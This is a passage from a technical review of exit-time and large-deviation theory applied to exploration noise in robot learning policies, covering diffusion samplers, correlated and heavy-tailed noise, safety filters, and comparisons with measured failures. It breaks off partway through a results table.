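where p₀ is the share of starting points on the dangerous side and p is the exact probability. Suppose p₀ is 1%, the gap is 10 and the valley lies 5 below the dangerous peak. At α = 1, reducing the leftover share to the size of p takes 5.4τ. At α = 0.5 it takes 15.4τ, and τ itself is about e⁵, or 148, times longer. The sampler therefore needs roughly 420 times as much running time to deliver the safety that the lower temperature promises.

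*Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) notes that sampling time grows exponentially with the distance between two Gaussian peaks. To avoid this, it proposes starting from real samples, which already contain each peak in about the right proportion. For a policy, these would be recorded actions. If 1% of the recordings were dangerous, the sampler would reproduce that share.

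Ki and colleagues saw incomplete mixing in a two-dimensional test with eight peaks on a circle, four of them about twice as high as the others. Their plain sampler placed only 57% of 10,000 samples near the high peaks, and lowering α barely changed where they landed. By the Boltzmann formula, the four lower peaks together should receive about one sample in 10,000 at α = 0.05.

With their settings for simulated robots, a short run of the sampler explores little. Over 20 steps with β = 0.0001, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.045 in each coordinate, which is small compared with the usual action range in such simulations, often −1 to 1. The sampler is therefore close to hill-climbing from a random start.

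### Several noise levels

To address this, Ki and colleagues first sample on a smoothed version of Q. They give the value network a noise level as an extra input and train it to predict the average Q of the clean actions that could have produced a given noisy action. At high noise levels, this averaging fills in the valleys of Q, so the sampler can move between peaks. The sampler then works through lower noise levels until the smoothed Q is almost the same as the original. The robot simulations use ten levels with two steps at each, and by their step-size formula, the standard deviation of the random part of a step falls from 1 to 0.01.

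In the eight-peak test, this brought 99.3% of samples close to the four high peaks, spread almost evenly among them. On nine simulated control tasks, the average normalised return at the end of training was 95.5, compared with 63.4 for the plain sampler.

That is a large improvement in ordinary performance but weak evidence about rare actions. Ten thousand samples cannot confirm a probability of one in 485 million. The four high peaks are also equally high, so symmetry alone would give them equal shares. Two uneven peaks are a harder test, because the sampler has to get a tiny share right. Smoothing can cause errors there, since averaging may make a tall, narrow peak appear lower than a broad one. With only two steps per level, the sampler may be unable to correct a wrong choice later.

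In the robot simulations, Ki and colleagues also rescale the gradient to length one at every step to stabilise training. This moves the samples away from the Boltzmann density even with unlimited time. In one dimension, the rescaling makes every slope equally steep, so a peak's effective height is its distance from the valley. Two peaks equally far from the valley then have equal probability at every temperature, even if their values differ by 10, so the static estimate of exp(−gap/α) no longer applies.

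### How a diffusion policy differs

A diffusion policy usually learns from examples of good behaviour instead of by maximising Q. In the version that *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses, a network takes the drone's state, the noisy action and the step number as input and predicts the noise in the action. At each step, the sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise (except at the last step) and clips the action to its allowed range.

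A diffusion policy changes the amount of noise on a fixed schedule during every decision. *DIA* (2026) describes this as a chain of K denoising steps inside each robot step, and points out that the same state and noisy action generally lead to different next steps at different noise levels. Kramers' formula assumes that the landscape and noise intensity stay constant long enough for the process to settle and stay settled until a rare crossing. In a diffusion policy, both change, and the process often finishes in a few dozen steps.

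A diffusion model's learned score may not be the gradient of any landscape, either. Langevin Q-Learning differentiates a network that outputs a single number, so its unscaled drift always points uphill on Q. The five diffusion models in Lakhani, Wu and colleagues' *Stochastic Diversity Windows* (2026) output a vector that predicts either the noise or the clean result. That design doesn't guarantee that the vectors are gradients of a single function. If they aren't, the height difference between two actions depends on the path between them, as it did for the drone's coupled coordinates, so the gap in exp(−gap/α) is not well defined.

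### Noise that dies out and noise that grows

Lakhani and colleagues measured how much the noise at each denoising step affects the final result. They recorded a complete run, then reran the sampler with only the random draw at one step replaced. The distance between the two outputs shows how much of that change survived.

The effect of early noise varied widely between models. In PushT, where a robot pushes a block into place, later sampling steps reduced that effect by several orders of magnitude, so the last draws had the most effect on the result. In a motion planner for a robot arm, later steps also weakened early noise, but it started so large that it still had the greatest effect. In a maze task, some early changes kept their full size or grew.

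Such differences can arise when denoising steps repeatedly shrink or enlarge an existing difference. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, a hundred steps reduce it to 0.003% of its original size, whereas multiplying by 1.01 each time increases it to 2.7 times its original size. Near the dividing line between two peaks, a tiny early difference can send the action to the other side. Lakhani and colleagues do not establish which mechanism produced their results.

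They also amplified the noise. In the arm planner with extra guidance away from obstacles, multiplying the noise by four during the five most sensitive steps increased the variety of successful paths by 4.30 on their distance measure. The same change at the opposite end of the schedule increased it by 0.03. On one maze task, tripling the noise during five sensitive steps cut the number of successful paths per batch from 44 to 35. An engineer who adds up the noise variance over all steps, as one can for the toy drone, would miss these differences.

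Some policies put all their randomness into the starting draw. A flow-matching policy, for example, turns the draw into an action by following a learned velocity, with no further noise. The chance of a dangerous action is then the chance of drawing starting noise that leads to one. *FASTER* (Dong, Swerdlow and colleagues, 2026) found that the starting noise largely determines the differences between sampled actions in its robot-arm tasks. It trains a network to score several candidate draws, so that the policy needs to denoise only the most promising one. If 1% of draws led to a dangerous action and the network always ranked those lower, a policy with eight independent candidates would choose a dangerous draw only when all eight were dangerous, which would happen once in 10¹⁶ decisions. However, an error in the estimated value could make the network prefer a dangerous draw.

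### How much starting noise a policy tolerates

Reducing the spread of the starting noise looks like an easy way to reduce risk. Suppose a one-dimensional sampler starts from a standard Gaussian and 1% of its draws land on the dangerous side of a threshold. Halving the spread would cut that share to about 1.6 in a million.

Reducing the starting noise may make a large policy fail. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the starting noise of four pretrained policies by different constants and measured how often each still completed its task. Cosmos3-Edge, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, failed outside a range of 0.95 to 1.05 times the normal noise size. DreamZero-14B, a model of the same kind, kept its success rate from 0.1 to 1.2 times the normal size and failed by 1.5 times. *LoRN* ran only 100 trials per noise size for each of these two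 models, which is too few to show whether smaller noise makes rare failures rarer.

Despite the narrow range, Cosmos3-Edge is unlikely to fail by chance in normal use. It starts from 506,880 random numbers, and their overall size varies by only about 0.1% between draws, so a 5% deviation would be about 50 standard deviations. For a small diffusion policy with 28 random numbers, the size varies by about 13%, so ordinary draws cover a much wider range. The danger for a large model comes from changes that engineers make on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that an existing steering method gave Cosmos3-Edge noise of 0.003 times the normal size, and the robot never succeeded.

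Other noise in the model may affect the actions more than the action noise does. When Liu and colleagues redrew only the video noise in three such models, the actions changed 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as when they redrew only the action noise.

### Removing risky samples during denoising

An engineer can also check actions for danger while the sampler is still building them. One approach adds a risk penalty to the score. This multiplies each action's probability by exp(−penalty), so a dangerous action becomes less likely but never impossible. *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) shows in a one-dimensional example that a weak penalty leaves unsafe actions in place, while a strong one also removes some good options.

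The sampler therefore enforces the limit directly. Early in denoising, it redraws the noise until the next version of the planned path passes a risk check. Later it moves an unsafe path back towards the previous safe one, and near the end it shrinks the planned movement towards standing still. On a four-legged robot at NASA's Mars Yard, a test site that imitates Martian terrain, this cut the share of runs with a fall or a step onto a serious hazard from 30% to 6.67% on an easy course and from 48.57% to 14.28% on a hard one, but the robot reached its goal slightly less often.

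A much simpler filter may do nearly as well. In simulation, Thakker and colleagues also tried cutting off each finished path just before its first predicted collision. Both this filter and their main method eliminated safety failures, and the robot reached its goal in 46.67% of runs with the simple filter and 50% with the main method. They did not report the simple filter's results at the Mars Yard.

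Correcting an unsafe action works poorly when the sampler has already settled on a blocked route. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) explains that a correction can push the action out of the unsafe region without moving it to another peak of the policy's action distribution. Its sampler finds the nearest safe action, adds noise in proportion to the distance moved, and denoises again. An action that starts farther from safety gets more noise, so it has a better chance of reaching a different peak.

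They tested this on a simulated arm that takes a cube from a shelf among obstacles absent from its training:

| Method | Collisions | Task completed without collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 80.0% | 3.3% |
| Redraw up to 100 times | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| Penalty guidance | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| Move to nearest safe action | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| CS-Pi | 3.3% | 81.3% |

Penalty guidance had the fewest collisions, but it often also kept the arm away from the cube. On a real arm, CS-Pi completed the task safely in 55% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for moving to the nearest safe action and 10% without a filter.

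Redrawing does badly in this test because safe actions are rare. In ordinary flight, where perhaps 1% of actions are dangerous, it would need only 1.01 draws on average. The remaining risk then comes from dangerous actions that the check misses. If the check misses one in a hundred, the drone takes a dangerous action every 200 seconds instead of every two. This hundredfold reduction is fixed, unlike the exponential gain from lowering α in an exact sampler.

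A filter can also approve a sequence of actions that is safe in itself but has no safe continuation, as with the vehicle three metres from the wall. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their method can do this because it checks only a short sequence at a time.

### From a risky action to an exit

A dangerous action does not always lead to a crash. The chance that an exit starts at a given step is the chance of a dangerous choice in the current state times the chance that this choice leads to an exit, averaged over the states the drone visits. Suppose the gap is 10 during the tenth of the flight when the drone is near an obstacle, and much larger elsewhere. If half of the dangerous choices near the obstacle end in a crash, an exact sampler at α = 1 causes one crash about every 2.4 hours. If the drone stayed near the obstacle, the sampler would make a dangerous choice every seven minutes.

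Some systems fail after one bad action. Schulte and colleagues' small drone, for example, can fail after a single imbalance between its rotors. In such systems, the exit rate falls like exp(−gap/α) as the temperature α is lowered, so the gap plays the same role as the barrier under small, continuous noise.

Other systems, like the toy drone, fail only after a run of bad actions. For an exact Boltzmann sampler with independent draws, the probabilities multiply and the gaps add, so the most likely exit is the sequence of actions with the smallest total gap. With Gaussian noise, each draw ξ has a gap of ξ²/2, and their sum gives the same exponent as the most likely sequence of draws found earlier. If a sampler that cannot cross between peaks independently makes 1% of its actions dangerous, and a crash takes five dangerous actions in a row, the average wait at 50 decisions a second is about 6.4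 years.

That protection disappears if the draws are not independent. A sampler that saves time by starting each decision from the previous action could stay on the dangerous peak for many decisions. Many diffusion policies have a similar problem because each draw produces a chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the robots executed between 4 and 50 actions from each chunk. If the drone executes ten actions per draw and 1% of draws produce a dangerous chunk, it executes ten bad actions in a row about every 20 seconds.

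## When does the exponential law give the wrong answer?

The exponential law assumes that the noise is Gaussian, weak, equally strong everywhere and independent from one step to the next, that time steps are short, and that the policy stays the same. A policy that executes several actions from one draw breaks the independence assumption. When an assumption fails, the estimated time to failure may be too short, which makes the policy look riskier than it is, or too long, which is more dangerous.

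### Pushes that last

Woillez, Kafri and Lecomte (2019), in *Nonlocal stationary probability distributions and escape rates for an active Ornstein–Uhlenbeck particle*, study a particle driven by a random velocity with memory. Its values at two moments a time t apart have covariance (D/τ)exp(−t/τ), where τ is the correlation time. As τ shrinks to zero, this becomes the standard model with ε = D. For a drift of −kx and a limit at distance L, their exact solution replaces the exponent H/ε by

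kL²(1 + kτ)/(2D).

This seems to make correlated noise safer, because the exponent grows with τ. But it holds D fixed, and the variance of the push, D/τ, then shrinks as τ grows. A designer of exploration noise usually fixes the standard deviation s instead. D is then s²τ, and the exponent becomes

kL²(k + 1/τ)/(2s²),

which falls as τ grows. For the toy drone at s = 0.2 m/s, it is 49.5 for a correlation time of 0.1 s and 9 for one second, compared with 180 for independent draws. With τ = 1 s the drone's position has a standard deviation of 14 cm instead of 3.2 cm, and the drone leaves its safe set after about seven hours on average instead of 10⁷⁷ seconds.

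People who train policies often choose correlated noise. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it when a learner needs to visit more states. In *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026), random paths driven by white noise stayed too close to the centre to explore well. However, staying near the centre helps a drone stay within its crash limit.

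For very long correlation times, the exponent tends to (kL)²/(2s²), which depends on the ratio of the strongest inward pull to the typical push, not on the height of the barrier. Woillez and colleagues show that in general landscapes too, a persistent push has to overcome the largest restoring force on the way out. In *Active escape dynamics* (2018), Caprini, Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues simulated a particle in a landscape with two valleys, where the largest restoring force towards the nearer valley was 3.85 and the typical push was 10. The particle jumped between the valleys frequently, and the usual approximation for short correlation times failed near the top of the barrier.

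The location of the exit can also change. *Activated escape of a self-propelled particle from a metastable state* (2019) found that a particle with persistent propulsion may leave over the higher of two barriers, and that its route can switch abruptly as its speed changes. Crossing a high barrier with a gentle slope takes a weaker push than crossing a low, steep one. An engineer who used the ordinary quasipotential to decide which limit to monitor could therefore choose the wrong one.

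More persistence can also delay exits. In *Correlated escape of active particles across a potential barrier* (2021), the mean escape time was shortest at an intermediate persistence time and grew linearly as persistence increased further. If the current push is too weak to cause an exit, the particle has to wait for it to change, and a more persistent push takes longer to change. In the extreme case, the push stays fixed for a whole episode, like the parameter noise described earlier.

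### One large jump

A draw has to reach 12 m/s to carry the toy drone from the set point to its limit in one step. At s = 0.2 m/s that is 60 standard deviations, which a Gaussian will never produce in practice. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails, and the chance of a draw larger than z falls only like 1/z³. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it exceeds 12 m/s in either direction about once in 510,000 draws. The drone then leaves after about seven hours on average, by coincidence the same as with the correlated noise. Halving s makes this wait eight times longer, whereas with Gaussian noise it raises the exponent in the exponential law from 180 to 720.

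*First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) explains that with power-law tails, the state leaves in one big jump instead of climbing the barrier, so the exit time depends on the width of the safe set, not the height of the barrier. Yang and Duan (2008), in *An intermediate regime for exit phenomena driven by non-Gaussian Lévy noises*, found an intermediate class of noise for which the mean exit time grows faster than any power of the inverse noise intensity but more slowly than an exponential.

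Clipping changes the picture, because a clipped jump may be too short to reach the boundary. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, worked out what happens then. At each step of their model, the state moves by h times the drift plus h times a random draw, and the chance of a draw larger than z falls like z^(−q), with q above 1. Without clipping, the number of steps until exit grows like 1/h^q. If each step, drift included, can be at most b long, an exit needs several large jumps. When the drift always pulls towards the set point, the number needed is

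J = r/b, rounded up,

where r is the distance to the nearest part of the boundary. The exit time then grows like 1/h^(1 + J(q − 1)). Each extra jump adds q − 1 to the power, so a small change in the clipping level has either no effect on the power or a sudden one. In several dimensions the drift can carry the state towards the boundary between jumps, so counting the jumps is harder.

Their numerical example has q = 1.2 and a boundary 0.64 from the resting point. The table compares the effect of cutting h to a tenth with the effect the same cut would have with Gaussian draws in the same model, where ε is proportional to h.

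| Noise | Jumps needed | Growth of the exit time when h falls tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy-tailed, unclipped | 1 | 16 times |
| Heavy-tailed, clipped at 0.5 | 2 | 25 times |
| Heavy-tailed, clipped at 0.28 | 3 | 40 times |
| Gaussian, starting from H/ε = 5 | No single jump | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times (exponential factor only) |

Wang and Rhee's simulations, averaged over 20 runs per setting, followed the predicted powers. Runs reached the cap of 50 million steps only at a clipping level of 0.28 and h = 0.001, so the average for that setting is an underestimate.

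Clipping can still help a lot at a fixed noise level. If the toy drone clips its heavy-tailed draws at 8 m/s, no single draw moves it more than 0.4 m. To leave the safe region, it then needs two large draws in the same direction within about 0.7 seconds, and the mean exit time rises from seven hours to most of a year. The clip is at 40 standard deviations, so it would make no practical difference to Gaussian noise.

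### Noise with a hard limit

A tighter clip can make exits impossible. The toy drone's inward speed at its limit is 0.6 m/s, so if no draw is larger than that, the noise cannot carry the drone past the limit. At s = 0.2 m/s, a 0.6 m/s clip is three standard deviations and changes only 0.27% of Gaussian draws. The exponential law still gives a finite exit time, so it overestimates the risk of exit.

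With the clip at 0.65 m/s, exits are possible but need a longer path. Without the clip, the most likely exit path ends with a push of 1.2 m/s, which the clip rules out. The noise must instead push at nearly full strength for almost two seconds, which raises the exponent in the continuous model from 180 to at least 250.

These results depend on clipping the noise before adding it to the command. Motors clip the total command, which protects less. If the motors allow at most 0.5 m/s and the noise is an unclipped Gaussian, a large enough draw can turn the inward command into an outward one at full speed. 24 such steps in a row carry the drone to its limit.

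Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, study the largest persistent disturbance that a system can withstand without leaving its basin of attraction. In one dimension, a disturbance must exceed the strongest inward drift between the set point and the edge of the basin to push the system out. This threshold cannot be inferred from the drift near the set point. For example, a drift of −x + x²/w is about −x near the set point for every w, but the edge of the basin is at w and the threshold is w/4. If w is 0.6 m, the drone can withstand only 0.15 m/s. They also prove that the threshold changes little with the control rate when steps are short. For a drift whose speed changes by at most 1 m/s per metre and a step of 0.05 s, the threshold is between 0.952 and 1.025 times its continuous-time value.

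Above the threshold, some sequence of allowed pushes leads out, but its probability depends on the noise distribution. If the draws are independent and can take any value up to the limit, an exit has positive probability. To make an exit certain, Yu and Wang need the stronger condition that, from every state the drone can reach, the probability of leaving within N steps is at least p. The mean exit time is then at most N/p.

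*Escape from attracting sets in randomly perturbed systems* (Rodrigues, Grebogi and de Moura, 2010) estimates the mean exit time just above the threshold for systems with two coordinates and discrete steps. If ξ is the maximum noise and ξ_c the threshold, the mean exit time is proportional to (ξ − ξ_c)^(−3/2). Simulations of two standard maps gave powers of about 1.7 and 1.6, but moving the threshold within its error range varies the first power between 1.5 and 2.0. The estimate also assumes that the noisy state spreads fairly evenly over the region it can reach. The toy drone spends almost no time near the edge of that region, because getting there takes dozens of nearly maximal noise draws in a row. Its exit time would therefore grow faster than this power law as the noise falls toward the threshold.

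### Noise that depends on the state

Some policies explore more when they are uncertain, which often means in unfamiliar states far from normal operation. The noise intensity then varies with position, and the same push costs less where the noise is stronger. In one dimension the exponent becomes

∫ |b(x)|/ε(x) dx,

taken from the set point to the limit. Suppose the toy drone's s rises steadily from 0.5 m/s at the set point to 1 m/s at the limit. The exponent is then 11.1. It would be 28.8 if s stayed at 0.5 m/s, and 7.2 if it were 1 m/s everywhere.

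An engineer who measured the noise during ordinary flight would mostly see its value near the set point and so use 28.8. The exponential factor would then be about 50 million times too large. If the policy becomes less random near danger, the factor is too small and the estimate is too cautious.

The prefactor also changes. When the size of the noise depends on the state, the continuous equation needs a rule for where in each small step to evaluate that size. The drone's controller sets the size from the state at the start of the step. Moreno, Barci and González Arenas (2019), in *State dependent diffusion in a bistable potential*, calculated the corrections to Kramers' rate for a general choice of rule and confirmed them by simulation.

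With heavy-tailed draws, the noise size between the set point and the boundary matters much less. In *First exit times of solutions of stochastic differential equations* (2012), an exit happens when one large jump, scaled by the noise size at the current state, takes the system outside the region. The drone is nearly always near the set point before that jump, so the noise size measured in ordinary flight is the right one to use.

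### Noise that is not small

The exponential law applies to weak noise, and even the Eyring–Kramers formula has an error term. *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (Berglund and Gentz, 2009) gives the relative size of this error as a constant times √ε·|log ε|. At ε = 0.1, this expression is 0.73 before multiplying by the constant, so the theorem guarantees little, although the formula may still be accurate.

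The earlier example with drift −x and limits at ±1 shows how the formula for a limit on a slope behaves as the noise grows:

| H/ε | Formula with prefactor | Exact mean time | Formula ÷ exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.63 | 4.50 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 0.60 | 3.5 |

The close agreement at H/ε = 2 is a coincidence. The formula is 11% too low at H/ε = 5 and 67% too high at H/ε = 1, so its error must cross zero somewhere in between. In the last two rows, the state leaves within about one and a half settling times, so it never settles into a long-lived pattern. The starting point therefore affects the result, and a constant failure rate no longer describes the early part of the flight.

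An error of a factor of two or three is tolerable in a direct estimate, but it becomes serious when someone fits the law to noisy tests and extrapolates to quiet operation. In the continuous model, the toy drone lasts 0.60 seconds on average at s = 3.8 m/s and 1.45 seconds at 2.7 m/s. Fitting C·exp(H/ε) to these two times, with C constant, predicts that it would last 19 million years at 0.6 m/s, when the correct answer is 3.1 years. The fit attributes the whole change in exit time to a barrier, so its estimate of the barrier is 77% too high. Tests at 1.9 and 1.2 m/s, where the drone lasts 4.5 and 66 seconds, give a prediction of 1.4 years. These tests are far more informative because H/ε is 2 and 5, and they take little longer to run.

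### Long steps and sudden failures

The continuous model also assumes that the state changes little during one step, which is true at the toy drone's original gain. At a gain of κ = 20 per second, the position depends only on the latest draw, so a single draw of 12 m/s causes an exit. At s = 3 m/s, that is a four-standard-deviation event, and the drone lasts about 13 minutes. The continuous formula predicts 27 hours because it gives an exponent of 16 instead of 8.

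*Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors* (2009) shows that the exponential law still holds in discrete time for one-dimensional maps with weak noise. But the barrier has to come from the discrete-time system, not from a differential equation that approximates it.

A robot that makes contact with the ground can fail in one step even when its motion is otherwise smooth. If a walking robot's foot normally clears an obstacle by a few millimetres, a slightly unlucky noise sample can make it trip. The failure boundary is then close to ordinary states, as it was for Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel, which mostly failed from normal speeds. Watching for a slow build-up towards failure would therefore give little warning.

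The boundary can also be so irregular that there is no single exit path. *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization* studied controllers that hold a chaotic system at a fixed point. In one case the basin of attraction was fractal, with fine structure at every scale. The escape paths varied about as much as the noise itself, and no particular sequence of pushes stood out. An importance sampler built around one path would miss many of these exits.

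### A policy that keeps changing

Training updates change the policy, and with it the drift, the basin and the barrier. The noise often changes too, and *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reducing it as training proceeds. So there is no fixed exit rate to estimate. If each version of the policy flies for much longer than its settling time, the expected number of exits is approximately the sum, over all versions, of exit rate times flying time.

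A few bad versions can dominate that sum. The toy drone at s = 0.6 m/s lasts 3.1 years. If an update changes its drift from −x to −x + x²/0.6, as in the example for bounded noise, the barrier falls from 0.18 to 0.06 and the drone reaches its limit after about 40 minutes on average. A test of small disturbances would detect little of this change. If one version in a hundred is like this and all versions fly for equally long, the average time to failure over training is about three days. The exponential law would give years if applied to the average barrier.

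Updates can also take a policy through a bifurcation, where resting points or saddles appear, merge or vanish. Berglund and Gentz point out that bifurcations are bound to occur when a landscape depends on a parameter. Near a bifurcation, the usual prefactor fails, and the barrier around a resting point that is about to vanish shrinks to zero.

Adding up exit rates gives the wrong answer if the policy is updated before the drone has settled. *Mean escape time over a fluctuating barrier* discusses a related physics problem in which the barrier varies at random. The mean escape time can be shortest when the barrier varies at an intermediate speed, an effect known as resonant activation. A formula for random barriers cannot simply be applied to training, because those fluctuations do not depend on where the particle is, whereas a learner updates its policy using the states the drone has just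 visited.

### Escapes in parameter space

Large-deviation theory also describes a different kind of exit in reinforcement learning, in which a policy's parameters leave the neighbourhood of one locally best solution for another. A policy-gradient method repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction it estimates will increase the expected reward. Because the estimates come from random episodes, the parameters follow a noisy path that may lead to such an exit. This need not cause a crash, and the new policy may be better.

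Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, wanted learners to leave local solutions sooner. They compared policies that draw Gaussian actions with policies that draw heavy-tailed ones. In their analysis, the time to leave a local solution grows exponentially with the inverse of the noise for Gaussian policies, but only as a power of the solution's width divided by the noise for heavy-tailed policies. One of their test problems is a car between two hills, with a reward of 10 on one side and 500 on the other, where a cautious learner can settle for the 10. In their experiments, heavy-tailed policies learned faster on problems with several misleading solutions.

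The analysis assumes that errors in the gradient have the same kind of heavy tails as the actions, which the paper's experiments support. It also assumes that only local minima, and no saddles, separate the local maxima. This is hard to satisfy with more than one parameter, because the easiest route between two maxima normally crosses a saddle. The comparison also leaves out physical risk. The large draws that move the parameters away from a poor solution can also push a drone out of its safe set in a single step.

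Later papers study how likely a learner is to stray once it is close to a good solution. Jongeneel, Kuhn and Li (2023), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the probability that the policy's expected cost exceeds the optimum by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of updates. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and requires learning to start near an optimal solution and gradient errors to have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The condition on the tails excludes the noise that Bedi and colleagues rely on. Qian and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, derived an exponential law for several learners playing a repeated game, with a fixed step size and noise that depends on the learners' current estimates. They argue that the probability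 of escaping from a neighbourhood of the stable point can be a better measure of an algorithm's quality than its typical error.

These probabilities are not crash rates. A policy whose expected cost is within 1% of the optimum may still crash once in a thousand flights if the cost function gives crashes little weight. Estimating the crash rate requires the machine's drift, noise and safe set under each policy the learner runs.

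## Do the estimates match failures seen during exploration?

A count of crashes reveals little about exploration noise until someone sorts the crashes by cause. There are four main causes:

- The controller fails even without noise, for instance because it learned to reach a goal quickly and drives through hazards on the way.
- The episode starts outside the basin of attraction, so the drift itself leads to failure.
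- The environment has changed since training. Lower friction or a longer delay alters the drift, and the basin may shrink or vanish.
- Noise carries a working controller out of a region where it would otherwise have stayed.

Exit theory predicts only how often noise pushes a robot with a working controller out of the safe region. In a simulator, an engineer can often find the cause of a failure by replaying the episode from the same starting state with the noise switched off. If the robot still fails, the noise was not needed to cause the failure. The engineer can then start the robot from its normal operating point to tell a bad start from a bad controller, and restore the original friction or delay to see whether a change in the environment was responsible. A small change in the motion may prevent a failure by luck, so comparing failure rates over many episodes is safer than relying on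 one replay.

A fall caused by a bad starting state is easy to mistake for a noise-driven exit from the safe region. *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker* simulated a two-legged walking model for 50 steps from every state on a grid, using the same push-off at each step. The starting states from which the model settled into its steady gait formed its basin. As the push-off grew stronger, this basin shifted within the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of push-offs prevents a fall. A walker that starts inside the kernel but outside the basin falls even without noise, although better push-offs would save it. Starting pose also contributed to some falls of the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, since ranking poses by predicted risk was enough to find a fall quickly.

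*SafeFall* (2025) reports six main failure factors in experiments on humanoid hardware, which rarely occur alone. A typical fall combines, for example, sensor drift with a push, or a slipping foot with a control delay. To train a fall predictor, *SafeFall* used 81,920 simulated trajectories with one to three factors in each, combined as often as they had occurred together on the hardware. Assigning each of those falls to a single cause would be arbitrary.

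### Predicted and measured exit times

Wijesundera, Halgamuge and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the mean first passage time (MFPT) to reach any state*, compared predicted exit times with those of a real machine. They rolled a 1.39 kg rimless wheel with eight spokes down a wooden ramp 50 times and recorded its speed with motion-capture cameras. The wheel failed when it stopped. They predicted the mean number of steps to failure with the transition-matrix method described earlier and with their own formula, based on how quickly a random walk spreads from its starting point. They also tested both methods on two simulated wheels with randomly varying ground friction.

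| Wheel | Observed mean steps | Transition matrix | Random-walk formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 13.7 | 10.3 (25% low) | 11.7 (15% low) |
| Simulated, friction noise 0.08 | 603.6 | 635.9 (5% high) | 594.9 (1% low) |
| Simulated, friction noise 0.07 | 2,334 | 2,441 (5% high) | 2,533 (9% high) |

The simulated results agree well, but the real wheel is a weak test. If its run lengths varied as much as an exponential law implies, the observed mean has a standard error of about 1.9 steps, and both predictions are within two standard errors of it. The 3.66 m ramp had room for only about 23 steps, so the experiment could not measure a long exit time. Wijesundera and colleagues also estimated the transition matrix and the formula's constants from the same runs they compared with the predictions. The comparison therefore checks whether these methods summarise the data correctly, but not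 whether they can predict unseen failures.

The two simulated wheels differ only in friction noise. Reducing this noise by an eighth made the wheel last 3.9 times longer, a steep change of the kind exit theory predicts. An exponential law in 1/s² fits both exit times with a prefactor of about seven steps and exponents of 4.4 and 5.8. But a power law in which exit time grows as (1/s)¹⁰ fits them equally well, because any formula with two free constants can fit two points. Both wheels also bounced by random amounts at each impact, and this second source of noise was the same for both.

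Physicists have tested Kramers' law much more strictly. They use two focused laser beams to create neighbouring wells that can hold a microscopic bead, and heat in the surrounding water occasionally kicks the bead from one well to the other. *Optical Tweezers* (2020) credits Simon, and later McCann, with the first such tests. The method in *Activated escape of periodically driven systems* has no adjustable parameters. The experimenter records how often the bead visits each position and calculates the energy landscape as U = −kT ln ρ, where ρ is the density of visits and kT is the thermal energy. They calculate Kramers' rate from the landscape's barrier and curvatures, then measure the rate directly by placing the bead in one well and timing how long it takes to leave. In *Universality in escape from a modulated potential well*, the calculated and measured rates agreed over four orders of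 magnitude.

The experiment can also test the prefactor separately. *Hopping of nanoparticles in optical tweezers governed by Mie resonances* (2025) describes how to extract it from the measured hopping rate and barrier height, and calculate it independently from the curvatures and the damping. The extraction needs a very accurate barrier height, because an error of kT/2 changes the extracted prefactor by a factor of 1.65.

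Another test is Kramers's prediction that the escape rate is highest at an intermediate friction. Strong friction slows the crossing, while very weak friction makes the particle exchange energy with its surroundings too slowly to climb out. In *Direct Measurement of Kramers Turnover with a Levitated Nanoparticle*, Rondin (2017) held a silica particle of 68 nm radius in a vacuum chamber and varied the friction by changing the gas pressure. According to the review *Levitated Nanoparticles for Microscopic Thermodynamics* (2018), the friction at which the rate peaked was in excellent agreement with the value predicted from the shape of the wells. This peak need not appear in a robot, because a robot's exploration noise does not weaken when its friction does.

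These experiments confirm the physics under favorable conditions, where the noise is thermal, the temperature is known, and the motion follows a smooth landscape. The experimenter also needs recorded visits to the top of the barrier to measure its height. A drone that has never been near its limit has no such record, so its barrier height has to be estimated from a model of its drift.

A changing landscape complicates the prediction even for a bead. *Universality in escape from a modulated potential well* varied the wells periodically and found that escapes were most likely when the barrier was lowest. With strong variation, the peak escape rate became comparable to the frequency of the variation, and the average rate was no longer the relevant measure. A drone that passes an obstacle once a minute could behave similarly.

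### Changing the noise but not the policy

To isolate the effect of exploration noise, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, froze trained policies and changed only the noise. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must stay within safety limits. They trained the policies for ten million steps with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with "Lagrangian" versions of both that penalise unsafe behaviour. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the actions, sized at 5% or 10% of the action range. An episode failed if the robot did not complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeded 100. The table gives the failure rates for two robots that have to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with 10,000 episodes per setting.

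| Robot and training algorithm | No added noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, PPO | 19.52% | 19.60% | 20.37% |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 13.69% | 13.96% | 14.01% |
| Car, TRPO | 19.70% | 20.15% | 19.38% |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.60% | 4.44% | 4.35% |
| Point robot, PPO | 10.60% | 10.90% | 10.37% |
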